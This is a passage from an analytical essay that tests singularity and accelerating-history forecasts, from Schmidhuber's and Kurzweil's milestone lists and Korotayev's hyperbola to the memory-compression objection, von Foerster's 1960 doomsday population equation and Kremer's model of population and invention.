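He reports that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but that only quarters seemed to work. Trying several ratios makes a lucky match more likely. It is also odd that only quarters work, since he had published a list based on halves eight years earlier. The two lists share some events and put them at different times:

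| Event | Years before Ω, dividing by two | Years before Ω, dividing by four |
|---|---|---|
| Humans settle the world | 40,960 | 52,600 |
| Agriculture, first settlements | 10,240 | 13,200 |
| Guns in China | 640 | 820 |
| The Web | 40 | 51 |

The second figure is always about 29 per cent larger than the first. If each list allows an error of 10 per cent, the ranges do not overlap, so no single date for the settling of the world can fit both. An error of 12.5 per cent would make them just meet. The newer list fits the evidence better for three of these events, and farming began roughly halfway between the two lists' dates.

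Dividing by four also skips every second milestone of the older list. The newer list omits writing, which Schmidhuber had called the most important invention of recorded history, and printing, because neither falls near a multiple of four. Since the pattern includes writing when the ratio is two but excludes it when the ratio is four, it is weak evidence of which events were decisive.

The last entry, still open, falls thirteen years before 2040, in 2027, which Schmidhuber rounds to about 2030. He thinks that perhaps only "human-dominated history" will end at Ω, not time itself. Curious machines that set their own goals would then move into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

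### The lists that Kurzweil and Panov used

Schmidhuber chose his own events, so one check is to use lists that other people made, as the physicist Theodore Modis did in 2002. He combined thirteen sets of milestones into a single list, drawing on scientific sources that included the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted these and similar lists on one chart to show that the events in all of them become more frequent towards the present. Using many lists spreads the choice of events over many people, though Schmidhuber objects that they are all contemporary and probably share a bias.

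Kurzweil based his dates of 2029 and 2045 mainly on the falling cost of computing, not on the chart. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence built in that year would far exceed the intelligence of all living people. Like Vinge, he extended an exponential trend to find when it would cross a threshold. The milestones illustrate a general acceleration, and his forecasts could fail even if the milestones really do converge.

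The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled another list, from the origin of life to the information revolution, and calculated a date from it. His rule is similar to Schmidhuber's, but each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017, slides) calls the result the "Panov–Diakonov singularity", after Panov and the historian Igor Diakonoff, and dates it to 2004, by which time the rule predicts an infinite number of revolutions that did not occur.

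### Korotayev's equation

Korotayev went back to these lists and looked for the curve that fits them best. He turned each list of dates into a series of rates, so that a gap of 50 years between two transitions counts as 0.02 transitions a year. One list came from Kurzweil's book. As Korotayev describes it, the series starts with the emergence of our galaxy and ends with the decoding of DNA. The equation on Korotayev's slides is

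y = 2.054/x^1.003

Here y is the number of transitions per year and x is the number of years left until the singularity, which he puts at 2029. The exponent is so close to 1 that he drops it and writes y = 2.054/x, the simplest form of hyperbolic growth. A constant of exactly 2 would give Schmidhuber's halving rule, so the two patterns are almost the same, although the events come from other people's lists. A curve of the same kind fitted to Panov's list converges in about 2027.

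To see what the equation claims, one can work out the average wait between transitions at different times.

| Years before 2029 | Average wait for the next transition |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 520 million years |
| 10,000 | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 49 years |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 3 | 18 months |

Korotayev reports an R² of 0.9989 for the power law he fitted to Kurzweil's list, where 1 would mean that the curve passes through every point. But the rates he fitted run from about one transition in five billion years to one in a few decades, and over such a wide range R² can be high even when individual rates are well off the curve. If the logarithms of the rates are spread evenly over eight powers of ten, and each rate is typically wrong by a factor of two, R² is still about 0.98. The high value is good evidence that the gaps on the list shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining, but much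 weaker evidence for the year in which they reach zero.

Panov's list gives 2004 with one method and 2027 with another. A difference of 23 years doesn't visibly change the position of an event that happened a billion years ago, or even 10,000 years ago, so the last few entries determine the date, as in Schmidhuber's list. This makes the agreement between 2027 and 2029 less remarkable. Both lists stop near the end of the twentieth century, when the gaps are a few decades long, and if the gaps keep halving, any such list must converge a few decades later.

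The equation also implies between four and five new transitions between 2000 and 2026, each supposedly as important as the beginning of agriculture. The recent progress of artificial intelligence might turn out to be one of them. It is hard to think of three or four others without counting things like the smartphone, and counting those would mean adding many inventions of similar importance to earlier centuries. So change has probably not accelerated as much as a hyperbola requires, though this doesn't mean it has slowed since 2000.

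### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev expects change to slow down after the singular date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, rejects Kurzweil's expectation that technology will speed up by many orders of magnitude near that date. P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time* quotes his comparison with a well-known formula that gives an infinite world population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev sees no grounds for expecting population growth to jump by a few orders of magnitude by that day, and no better grounds for expecting such a leap in technology in 2029.

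His negative conclusion is convincing, since no real rate can follow the formula to infinity. The slowdown is more speculative, because his equation describes a hyperbola, which has no inflection point, and so cannot show that one is coming.

Modis went further and fitted a curve that does have an inflection. He assumed that all the milestones on his list are equally important, and measured the importance of a milestone by multiplying the complexity it added by the time until the next one:

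importance = added complexity × time to the next milestone

If every milestone is equally important, halving the gap between milestones means doubling the added complexity. Modis compared an exponential curve with a logistic one and preferred the logistic. On that curve, complexity was already growing at its maximum rate when he wrote in 2002, so change should gradually slow and future milestones should be further and further apart. Kurzweil used the same lists and drew almost the opposite conclusion.

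Modis's forecast has the same weakness as the forecasts he disputes. Exponential and logistic curves look alike at first, so only the last few milestones can show which is right. Schmidhuber remarks that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. Adding or removing one milestone from the 1990s could change which curve is preferred. Modis also needs his assumption that milestones are equally important, because the gaps between them can't be used to measure complexity if some matter ten times as much as others.

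In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, tried to avoid depending on a handful of great events by counting thousands of innovations listed in a reference book on the history of science and technology. He divided the number in each period by the population of the world. Innovations per head rose until the late nineteenth century and have fallen since. He found a similar peak in American patents per head in the early twentieth century. He concluded that technology was approaching a limit, set either by what people can afford or by what the human brain can do.

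John Smart, a futurist who believes that change is accelerating, replied that such a count misses much of modern innovation, because more and more of it happens inside machines and software, where users don't notice it and the compilers of reference books have no reason to list it. A new phone may contain hundreds of improvements that would each have been a famous invention in 1870. His argument is plausible, but it makes acceleration hard to test, because one can always suppose that the missing innovations are hidden.

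Huebner's result is also weaker evidence about convergence than it seems, because he divided by a fast-growing population. The world's population roughly quadrupled in the twentieth century. If innovations per head had fallen by half in that time, the total number per year would still have doubled, and milestones could have kept moving closer together. If his figures are right, they would weaken the Extropians' argument that a larger population finds the next technology sooner, since each person would be contributing less and less.

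## Does history accelerate, or only our record of it?

The people who choose milestones all live at the recent end of history, and in 2006 Schmidhuber raised this as an objection to his own list. He suggested that people, societies and their history books give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length going back, so that the years between two and four lifetimes ago get about as much as the years between four and eight. Important events would then seem to crowd together towards the present whatever had really happened. Schmidhuber (2012) updated the paper but still left this memory-compression hypothesis an open question.

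### What a compressed memory would produce

Suppose that important events have always come at the same rate, say ten per century. A historian writing in year T has room for one event from 20 to 40 years ago, one from 40 to 80 years ago, one from 80 to 160 years ago, and so on. The most recent of these intervals contains two events, and the historian keeps one. The interval from 1,280 to 2,560 years ago contains 128 events, and the historian again keeps one. If the latest entry on the list is a years old and the others fall at similar points in their intervals, the entries lie near

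T − a, T − 2a, T − 4a, T − 8a, ...

This is Schmidhuber's halving pattern read forwards, which converges one full gap after the latest entry. The last gap here is *a* years long and the latest entry is at *T* − *a*, so the series converges at *T*, the year the list is written, whether that is 1006 or 2006.

Compressed memory also produces the curve that Korotayev fitted to other people's lists. If a historian keeps the same number of events from every doubling, the number kept per year falls in inverse proportion to their age:

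remembered events per year = C/(T − t)

Here C depends only on how many events the historian has room for. This is Korotayev's equation with the year of writing in place of the date of the singularity. We therefore can't tell from his very close fit whether history is speeding up or historians are forgetting more of the distant past.

Schmidhuber also mentions a harsher kind of forgetting, in which all events older than n years share an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. Each doubling of age then gets half as much memory as the previous, more recent one, and the number of remembered events per year falls with the square of their age. A list of events remembered this way would also converge on T, but with an exponent of 2. Korotayev found an exponent of 1.003 for Kurzweil's list, so if forgetting produced that curve, it was the milder kind.

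It is easy to make a list that converges on the year of writing. The table does this for 2006, with a = 16.

| Years before 2006 | Implied date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 43 BC | Roman Republic becomes an empire (27 BC) |
| 1,024 | 982 | First known gunpowder recipes, in China (1044) |
| 512 | 1494 | Columbus reaches America (1492) |
| 256 | 1750 | Industrial Revolution begins (about 1760) |
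| 128 | 1878 | Edison's light bulb (1879) |
| 64 | 1942 | First nuclear reactor (1942) |
| 32 | 1974 | Altair personal computer (1975) |
| 16 | 1990 | World Wide Web (1990) |

Every event is within 7 per cent of the rule's prediction, which is closer than Schmidhuber requires. These events are in the table only because they fit, but the events in a list that converges on 2040 may also have been chosen for their fit.

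The simplest form of the hypothesis predicts convergence in the year of writing, but Schmidhuber's Ω was 34 years away when he published his list, and Korotayev's curves for the Kurzweil and Panov lists converge in the late 2020s. Caution about recent events could explain the difference. An author who thinks it is too early to judge the last few decades will leave out some events from that period, so the entries crowd together less near the end and the fitted curve reaches infinity later. Some of the acceleration may also be real.

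### The historian of 1525

Schmidhuber illustrates the illusion with an imaginary historian in 1525, who notices that printing reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus found America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones of 12, 6, 3 years and so on add up to 24, so history should converge in 1540.

By the same rule, the next upheavals were due in 1528 and 1534. Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1534, so the historian might have gone on believing the rule for a few more years.

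The parody shows how natural such a prediction could have seemed, but Schmidhuber doesn't name anyone who made it. His dates also fit the pattern a little too neatly. Historians usually date Gutenberg's press to about 1450 and the Reformation to 1517, which makes the gaps 42 and 25 years. If later gaps shrank in the same ratio, the series would converge in about 1554.

### Charts that end today

Kurzweil's best-known picture of accelerating history is titled "Countdown to Singularity". According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on his book's website, the horizontal axis shows each event's age in years before the present, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. In one version both axes are logarithmic, so the period from one to ten years ago is as wide as the period from 100 million to a billion years ago.

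The events lie close to a straight diagonal line, which on these axes means that the gaps between them shrink in proportion to their age and reach zero at the present. In September 2005 Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line past the last plotted events and asked why the singularity was not "right on our doorstep". Kurzweil had put it 40 years away.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that any graph of this kind will show a singularity at time zero. This is too strong, because a list with one event per century would give a level line. But if the line does slope down steadily to the end, it points to the date from which the graph's author measured age.

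Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the example works just as well with an earlier year.) Kelly's point holds for an exponential curve, on which no date is special.

A list that really converged on 2040 would have bent the line on Franklin's chart. Schmidhuber's dates converge on 2040 by construction. Measured from 1800, the gap between the milestone of 3100 BC and the next one is 52 per cent of the earlier milestone's age. The figure rises to 62 per cent for the milestone of AD 760 and 80 per cent for that of 1400. A careful reader could have seen from the bend that the gaps were not about to vanish. To get a straight line, Franklin would have needed a different list with more events from his own time. Kelly's example therefore works only if people in 1800 chose their milestones in the way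 that the memory-compression hypothesis suggests.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that one may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear and one has checked that nothing will stop the trend. His singularity was also not a point of infinite growth. He pointed out that most people did not notice when the early Internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, while the same kind of doubling from 10 million nodes changed the world.

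Kurzweil is right about the mathematics, but his answer means that the chart cannot supply a date, despite its title. He says it is meant only to show that change has accelerated. Compressed memory would produce the same line, so the chart isn't strong evidence of acceleration either.

### How little the distant past can fix

Schmidhuber allows a margin of 10 per cent, so an entry 640 years before Ω can date Ω only to within 64 years on either side. An entry has to be less than 100 years from Ω to date it to within ten years.

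Adding more old entries hardly helps. When statisticians combine independent estimates, they weight each one by the inverse square of its error. On a list whose intervals double going back, every entry has twice the error of the next more recent one and so a quarter of its weight. The weights add up to

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 4/3

so all the older entries together add only a third to the weight of the latest. The table shows how precisely Schmidhuber's list could fix Ω if one stopped at various milestones.

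| Latest milestone used | Error in Ω from that milestone alone | Error from the whole list up to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 64 years | 55 years |
| 1720 | 32 years | 28 years |
| 1880 | 16 years | 14 years |
| 1960 | 8 years | 7 years |
| 2000 | 4 years | 3.5 years |

These figures are generous because they assume that the halving rule and the choice of events are correct. The recent milestones that determine the date are also the most susceptible to the bias Schmidhuber describes, because an author remembers them or learned about them from people who did.

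### What people remember

In *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures* (2005), the psychologists Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues asked people in six Asian and six Western samples which events and people mattered most. More than two thirds of those they named belonged to the previous hundred years.

The follow-up, *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (Liu, Paez and colleagues, 2009), covered twelve more countries, including China, India, Russia, Brazil and Turkey. Between 2003 and 2006, about 1,600 university students imagined they were giving a seminar on world history and listed the seven most important events they would teach. On average, 72 per cent of the events came from the twentieth or twenty-first century, ranging from 62 per cent in Russia to 96 per cent in East Timor. Another 7 per cent came from the nineteenth century. Students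 in India and China also chose mostly recent events, despite the age of their civilisations, and none of the ten most common answers in India dated from before 1900.

These averages provide a rough test of Schmidhuber's rule. The table is based on the assumption that the events the students recalled span the period from one year ago to 5,000 years ago, and it includes the few events without a clear date among the oldest.

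| Period | Share of answers | Share per century | Share per doubling of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1900 | 72% | 69% | about 11% |
| Nineteenth century | 7% | 7% | about 7% |
| Before 1800 | 21% | 0.4% | about 4.5% |

The share of answers per century falls more than 150-fold from the latest period to the earliest, but the share per doubling falls by less than two thirds. Equal memory for each doubling therefore fits these answers only roughly, but much better than equal memory for each century. Memory also doesn't fade smoothly, since the most common answer overall was the Second World War, which had ended about sixty years earlier.

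Other surveys have also found a preference for recent events. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by James Pennebaker and colleagues as finding the same effect. Madoglou, Melista and Liaris-Hochhaus (2010), in *Representations of world events*, found it among Greeks and Germans, who concentrated on the Second World War and postwar European politics.

The students could still be right, because if important events have become more frequent, an unbiased person would also name mostly recent ones. Comparing surveys from different years is more revealing. In the 1990s, the French Revolution was among the ten most common answers in eight of twelve samples. In the later survey, it made the list in only three of twelve, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it in nine and the Iraq War in eight. The French Revolution had not become less important in a decade. The two surveys covered different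 countries, which may explain part of the change, but it is hard to believe that the date of asking had no effect.

School lessons cannot explain this preference. The newest events were too recent to be in most textbooks, and the preference was strongest in East Timor, where war had repeatedly interrupted the students' education. Liu and colleagues think news media and conversation are more likely causes. These presumably influence a palaeontologist listing major steps in evolution less than they influence a student answering a questionnaire about world history.

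In 2019, Cristian Candia and colleagues measured forgetting by tracking citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. Attention fell quickly at first and more slowly later, and the sum of two exponential curves described it well. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's rule, which requires forgetting to keep slowing indefinitely. If forgetting were exponential, people would remember almost nothing from a thousand years ago. But the study covered attention over years and decades, and historians deliberately look for older events that everyone else has forgotten.

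### Do many lists make many witnesses?

Kurzweil used fifteen other sources partly to answer the complaint that he had picked events to fit a line. Their agreement is evidence against independent mistakes, since averaging fifteen lists reduces the typical error from such mistakes to about a quarter of that in a single list. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the lists share, which was Schmidhuber's objection to these contemporary authors. They have also read many of the same books. For the question of convergence, fifteen lists from the late twentieth century may be little better evidence than one.

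The physical record has a similar bias. Wood rots, erosion destroys old rocks, and builders reuse stones from older buildings, so even an unbiased archaeologist will find fewer traces of a distant century than of a recent one.

But it is hard to explain the whole acceleration by forgetfulness about the distant past. Early humans made stone hand axes to much the same basic design for more than a million years. Archaeologists have found enormous numbers of these axes and have looked hard for innovations in between, so forgetfulness doesn't explain why the tools changed so little. Tools changed far more in any ten thousand years since farming began. Change has almost certainly become faster since the Stone Age, but that doesn't mean the gaps between great events have kept halving up to the present, and it gives no date at which they would vanish.

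### Dates within reach of a lifetime

Schmidhuber admits to another possible bias. He was born in 1963, so he should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, and he is very interested in witnessing Ω. He says this may lead him to find patterns that fit his wishes and ignore others.

Kelly turned this kind of suspicion into a rule, which he named after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, and Joel Garreau, a journalist. Both had noticed that people tend to expect the technologies they hope for within their own lifetimes. *The Maes-Garreau Point* defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while its maker is still alive. Under the "Maes-Garreau Law", most favourable predictions about future technology fall within that limit. Kelly admitted he had done little research to test it.

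Some famous dates seem to fit, but they prove very little. A middle-aged forecaster who expects something in about thirty years will nearly always name a date near the end of a normal life, even without any wish to see it. Schmidhuber would be 77 in 2040. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029, though 97 in 2045. Henry Adams, born in 1838, would have been 83 in 1921, but he died in 1918.

Testing the law means comparing younger forecasters with older ones. If people fit their predictions to their own lifetimes, a 30-year-old should expect a longer wait than a 70-year-old. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level artificial intelligence and found no sign of this. The most common prediction was that it lay 15 to 25 years ahead, whoever made it. In a later check, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted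 waiting time, so age would account for about 0.03 per cent of the variation. Its predictions overlap with Armstrong and Sotala's, so the check isn't fully independent.

Kelly's law therefore probably fails for artificial intelligence. Many people who forecast human-level machines fear them, so the law might still hold for predictions that people strongly want to come true, such as a cure for ageing. Schmidhuber could be biased even if most forecasters are not. But there is no good reason to dismiss a date merely because the forecaster might live to see it.

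### Evidence that could decide the matter

Old lists of historical events would be the best test. If history converges on about 2040, a list written in 1800 should also point to about 2040. If memory creates the pattern, the list should point to about 1800, or a few decades later if its author was cautious about including recent events.

Real examples exist, though they are hard to use. The Marquis de Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in 1794 while he was hiding from the French revolutionary government, divides history into nine past epochs and one future one. The later epochs begin or end with Alexander the Great, the decline of ancient science, the Crusades, printing, Descartes and the French Republic. If we date the decline of ancient science to about AD 500, the gaps are roughly 830, 600, 350, 190 and 150 years, so history speeds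 up in Condorcet's account too.

The old list's date of convergence depends on the method. By Schmidhuber's halving rule, the Crusades and printing give 1805, and printing and Descartes give 1824, as we would expect from compressed memory. But Descartes and the French Republic give 1947. A straight line through all five gaps reaches zero in about 2060, but this apparent support for Schmidhuber depends on the date chosen for the decline of ancient science. Putting it in 400 gives about 2160, and putting it in 600 gives about 1960. One list can't settle the question, but dozens might if somebody fixed the method of calculation before looking at them.

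The same applies to the choice of events. Researchers could write down what counts as a milestone, give the same instructions to people who don't know the purpose of the study, and have them search every period equally hard. They could also replace milestones with something measured the same way throughout history, such as the number of people alive.

Finally, the illusion can be tested by seeing whether the predicted dates move later as time passes. Schmidhuber has kept to about 2040 since 2003, but this is weak evidence against an illusion because he fixed Ω first and then looked for events to match it. New authors would have to compile lists from scratch. If lists compiled in 2050 converge on 2050 or 2080, memory compression will be a much better explanation than real convergence. If the convergence is real, milestones as important as writing or the steam engine should keep arriving on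 schedule. Under Schmidhuber's halving rule, the next ones after 2020 are due in 2030 and 2035.

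## Do population and economic growth point to a date?

Population counts avoid one weakness of milestone lists, because nobody has to decide which people matter. Since 1960 several researchers have fitted curves to world population and economic output, and some of the curves become infinite on a particular date. The best-known date was Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

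In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They started from the usual models of population, in which growth is exponential when there are no shortages. When food is limited, as it is for fruit flies in a milk bottle, the animals compete for it as they multiply, so their growth rate falls and their numbers level off on a logistic curve.

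Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and in the end the whole species might act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then cope better with nature than a smaller one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are positive constants, which they estimated from 24 figures for world population, starting at the time of Christ. The best fit was

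N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simplest form of hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The 24 figures typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This test resembles the one that old milestone lists would provide, but it is much weaker because it assumes that Charlemagne already had the right equation. In a lighter passage, the paper extends the curve backwards, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

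### How seriously did they mean it?

The date had an error of five and a half years either way, which is too large to identify a day. Even without that error, 2026.87 could mean any date from 12 to 16 November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies population, says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the date was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

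Von Foerster and his co-authors were more serious in their warning about overcrowding. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

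Von Foerster never quite admitted in print that his "doomsday" article was tongue-in-cheek. The historian MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he had trained as a magician and that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death, which is less funny than the published wording. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply before learning that the letter was also a joke. The complexity scientist Luis Rocha, who once discussed the article with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did it for them.

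According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, argues that von Foerster designed the equation to produce a doomsday, and that population warnings of this kind did harm. In the 1970s international agencies made birth control a condition of food aid, and there were forced sterilisations in South Asia. Woolhouse is right about the infinity, since the equation gives one for every positive value of k. But the equation still had to fit the data, and different data could have put the date centuries later.

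### The formula against the record

The table compares the formula with modern estimates of world population, in billions, at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's main error was predicting too few people. In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. By the figures above, the population was then more than a tenth above the formula's prediction. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby returned to the question in a 1987 letter, listed in the bibliography of his *Papers on World Population* as "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

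This success embarrassed demographers, who had objected to the paper from the start. They usually forecast population by estimating births and deaths in each age group, whereas von Foerster's group had only fitted a curve to the total. *Science* printed several rounds of letters. In the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than many demographic projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and some physicists took it up. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), Fowler still treated it as established that the increase in population depends on the square of its size.

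The critics' best argument was that people cannot multiply as fast as the formula requires. Population growth is the birth rate minus the death rate. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people, so at that birth rate growth could never exceed 3.5 per cent a year, even if nobody died. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1998. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, growth would be about 25 per cent. The formula passes that rate in late 2022. One day before the singularity it gives 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each, so most of the crowding would have to occur in the last few hours.

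The real growth rate was already falling when the formula seemed to be working best. It had peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. The formula's rate was lower then but kept rising, and it overtook the real rate in the mid-1970s. After that, the population's lead over the formula's prediction shrank. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the prediction in 1994, but the gap was by then so small that a revision of the estimates could reverse it.

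After that the formula failed quickly. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Nobody could have known in 1960 that the growth rate was about to peak.

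On the predicted day, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a Viennese palace. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that many of them laughed at the forecast, then discussed killer robots, antibiotic resistance and whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it.

The United Nations now expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by the end of the century, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports. The formula gives 10.3 billion for 2009. The UN's 2024 revision draws on censuses, registers and surveys from 237 countries and territories, according to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026).

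### Why growth sped up for so long

The curve worked for three decades after its publication, then failed. The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why it worked in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He combined two old ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that people multiply until there is barely enough food for everyone. Others had pointed out that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it.

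In Kremer's simplest model, N people farm a fixed amount of land with technology A:

output = A × N^α

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore A/N^(1−α). If it rises above the subsistence level s, people have more surviving children until it falls back to s. The population is then as large as technology allows:

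N^(1−α) = A/s

Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Technology then improves at a proportional rate of gN, where g is another constant. Since N can grow only as fast as A permits, its own proportional growth rate is gN/(1−α), which gives

dN/dt = gN²/(1−α)

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1, but it explains growth through ideas and food instead of coalitions. A larger population invents faster, its inventions feed more people, and the population, now larger, invents faster still. The model also explains why living standards hardly rose for thousands of years while technology improved, since the additional people consumed the gains.

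Kremer first checked the model against estimates of world population since one million BC, and found that for most of that time the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people. This is much the same pattern von Foerster had fitted. Kremer's second test is more interesting because it compares places instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the land routes between several inhabited regions. People in each region then had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions until European ships arrived around 1500 or later.

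If the model is right, the larger regions should have started with more people, invented more and become more densely populated. By Kremer's figures, the Old World had almost five people per square kilometre in 1500, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's density was roughly the same as Australia's, though its figure is very uncertain. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out thousands of years earlier.

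The ranking is almost exactly what Kremer predicted, but it rests on only five regions, and they differ in more than size. Much of Australia is desert. The Old World had horses, cattle and wheat, while the Americas had few large animals that people could domesticate. Historians' estimates of the population of the Americas before Columbus also differ several-fold, but even 60 million people, about four times Kremer's figure, would mean only 1.6 per square kilometre, which would not change the ranking. The test makes it more plausible that population and invention reinforced each other, but it can't show that they did so at the exact rate a hyperbola requires.

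### How the loop broke

Kremer's loop depends on people having more surviving children as they get richer, and they no longer do. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and now have slightly more than two. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The world birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk, which is the reduction von Foerster's group had called for. Some governments used coercion, as Woolhouse says, but births also fell steeply in countries that used none.

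Kremer allowed for this change in a fuller version of his model, where population growth rises with income at first and then falls. Once it falls, inventions can still make people richer, but they no longer lead to more inventors, so the feedback that made growth hyperbolic disappears.

In his essay *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) called 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He argued that better technology had supported more people, who then developed more technology, until people began having fewer children. Machines partly made up for the missing workers, but they could not do research. Alexander thought artificial intelligence might revive the process by turning money directly into researchers. He credited most of the good ideas in the essay to Paul Christiano, and the SSC Podcast version (2019) opens with a warning that the ideas are very speculative.

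### From people to output

If families no longer respond to greater wealth by having more children, wealth per person can grow faster. World output might therefore have kept growing hyperbolically after population stopped doing so, and several researchers have looked for a date for the singularity in economic data.

Johansen and Sornette fitted world population, world output and several stock-market indices up to about 2000, and concluded that they all pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Their method does not inspire much confidence in that date. A smooth curve fitted to the population figures became infinite in 2078. They then added an oscillation that speeds up as the date approaches, a pattern they knew from research on cracking materials and stock-market crashes. This gave two solutions, in 2056 and 2079.

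They tested how firm the better solution was by comparing fits to eight versions of the data: the original series, the same series with an estimate for 1999 added, and six shorter ones that left out one to three points at the beginning or the end. Seven versions gave a date of roughly 2052, but the one that stopped in 1970 did not. A close fit isn't surprising, because the curve with the wave has seven adjustable constants and there are few population figures from before the twentieth century. For economic output, they fitted the logarithm of the figures, which implies growth even faster than a hyperbola.

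For the Dow Jones index, a measure of American share prices, the best fit gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette had rejected most of the other solutions because their constants did not resemble those from earlier crashes. They also extended the curve to forecast that the Dow would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking this with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. It would then have had to rise by another 150 per cent in about two and a half years to reach 100,000 by the end of 2026.

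They already knew that population growth was slowing, and dated its peak to 1970. They argued that real singularities are always rounded off, because friction and the finite size of a system dominate near the critical date. The slowdown began about 80 years early, which is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied, so they took it as a sign that the change of regime had started. This may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because acceleration then counts as evidence for the singularity and deceleration as evidence that it has begun.

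Hanson, who had organised the debate on Vinge's ideas, described growth differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that a few exponential phases fit two million years of economic growth about as well as such rough data allow. World output doubled very roughly every 225,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. In each phase output grew by a factor of a few hundred before a much faster phase replaced it.

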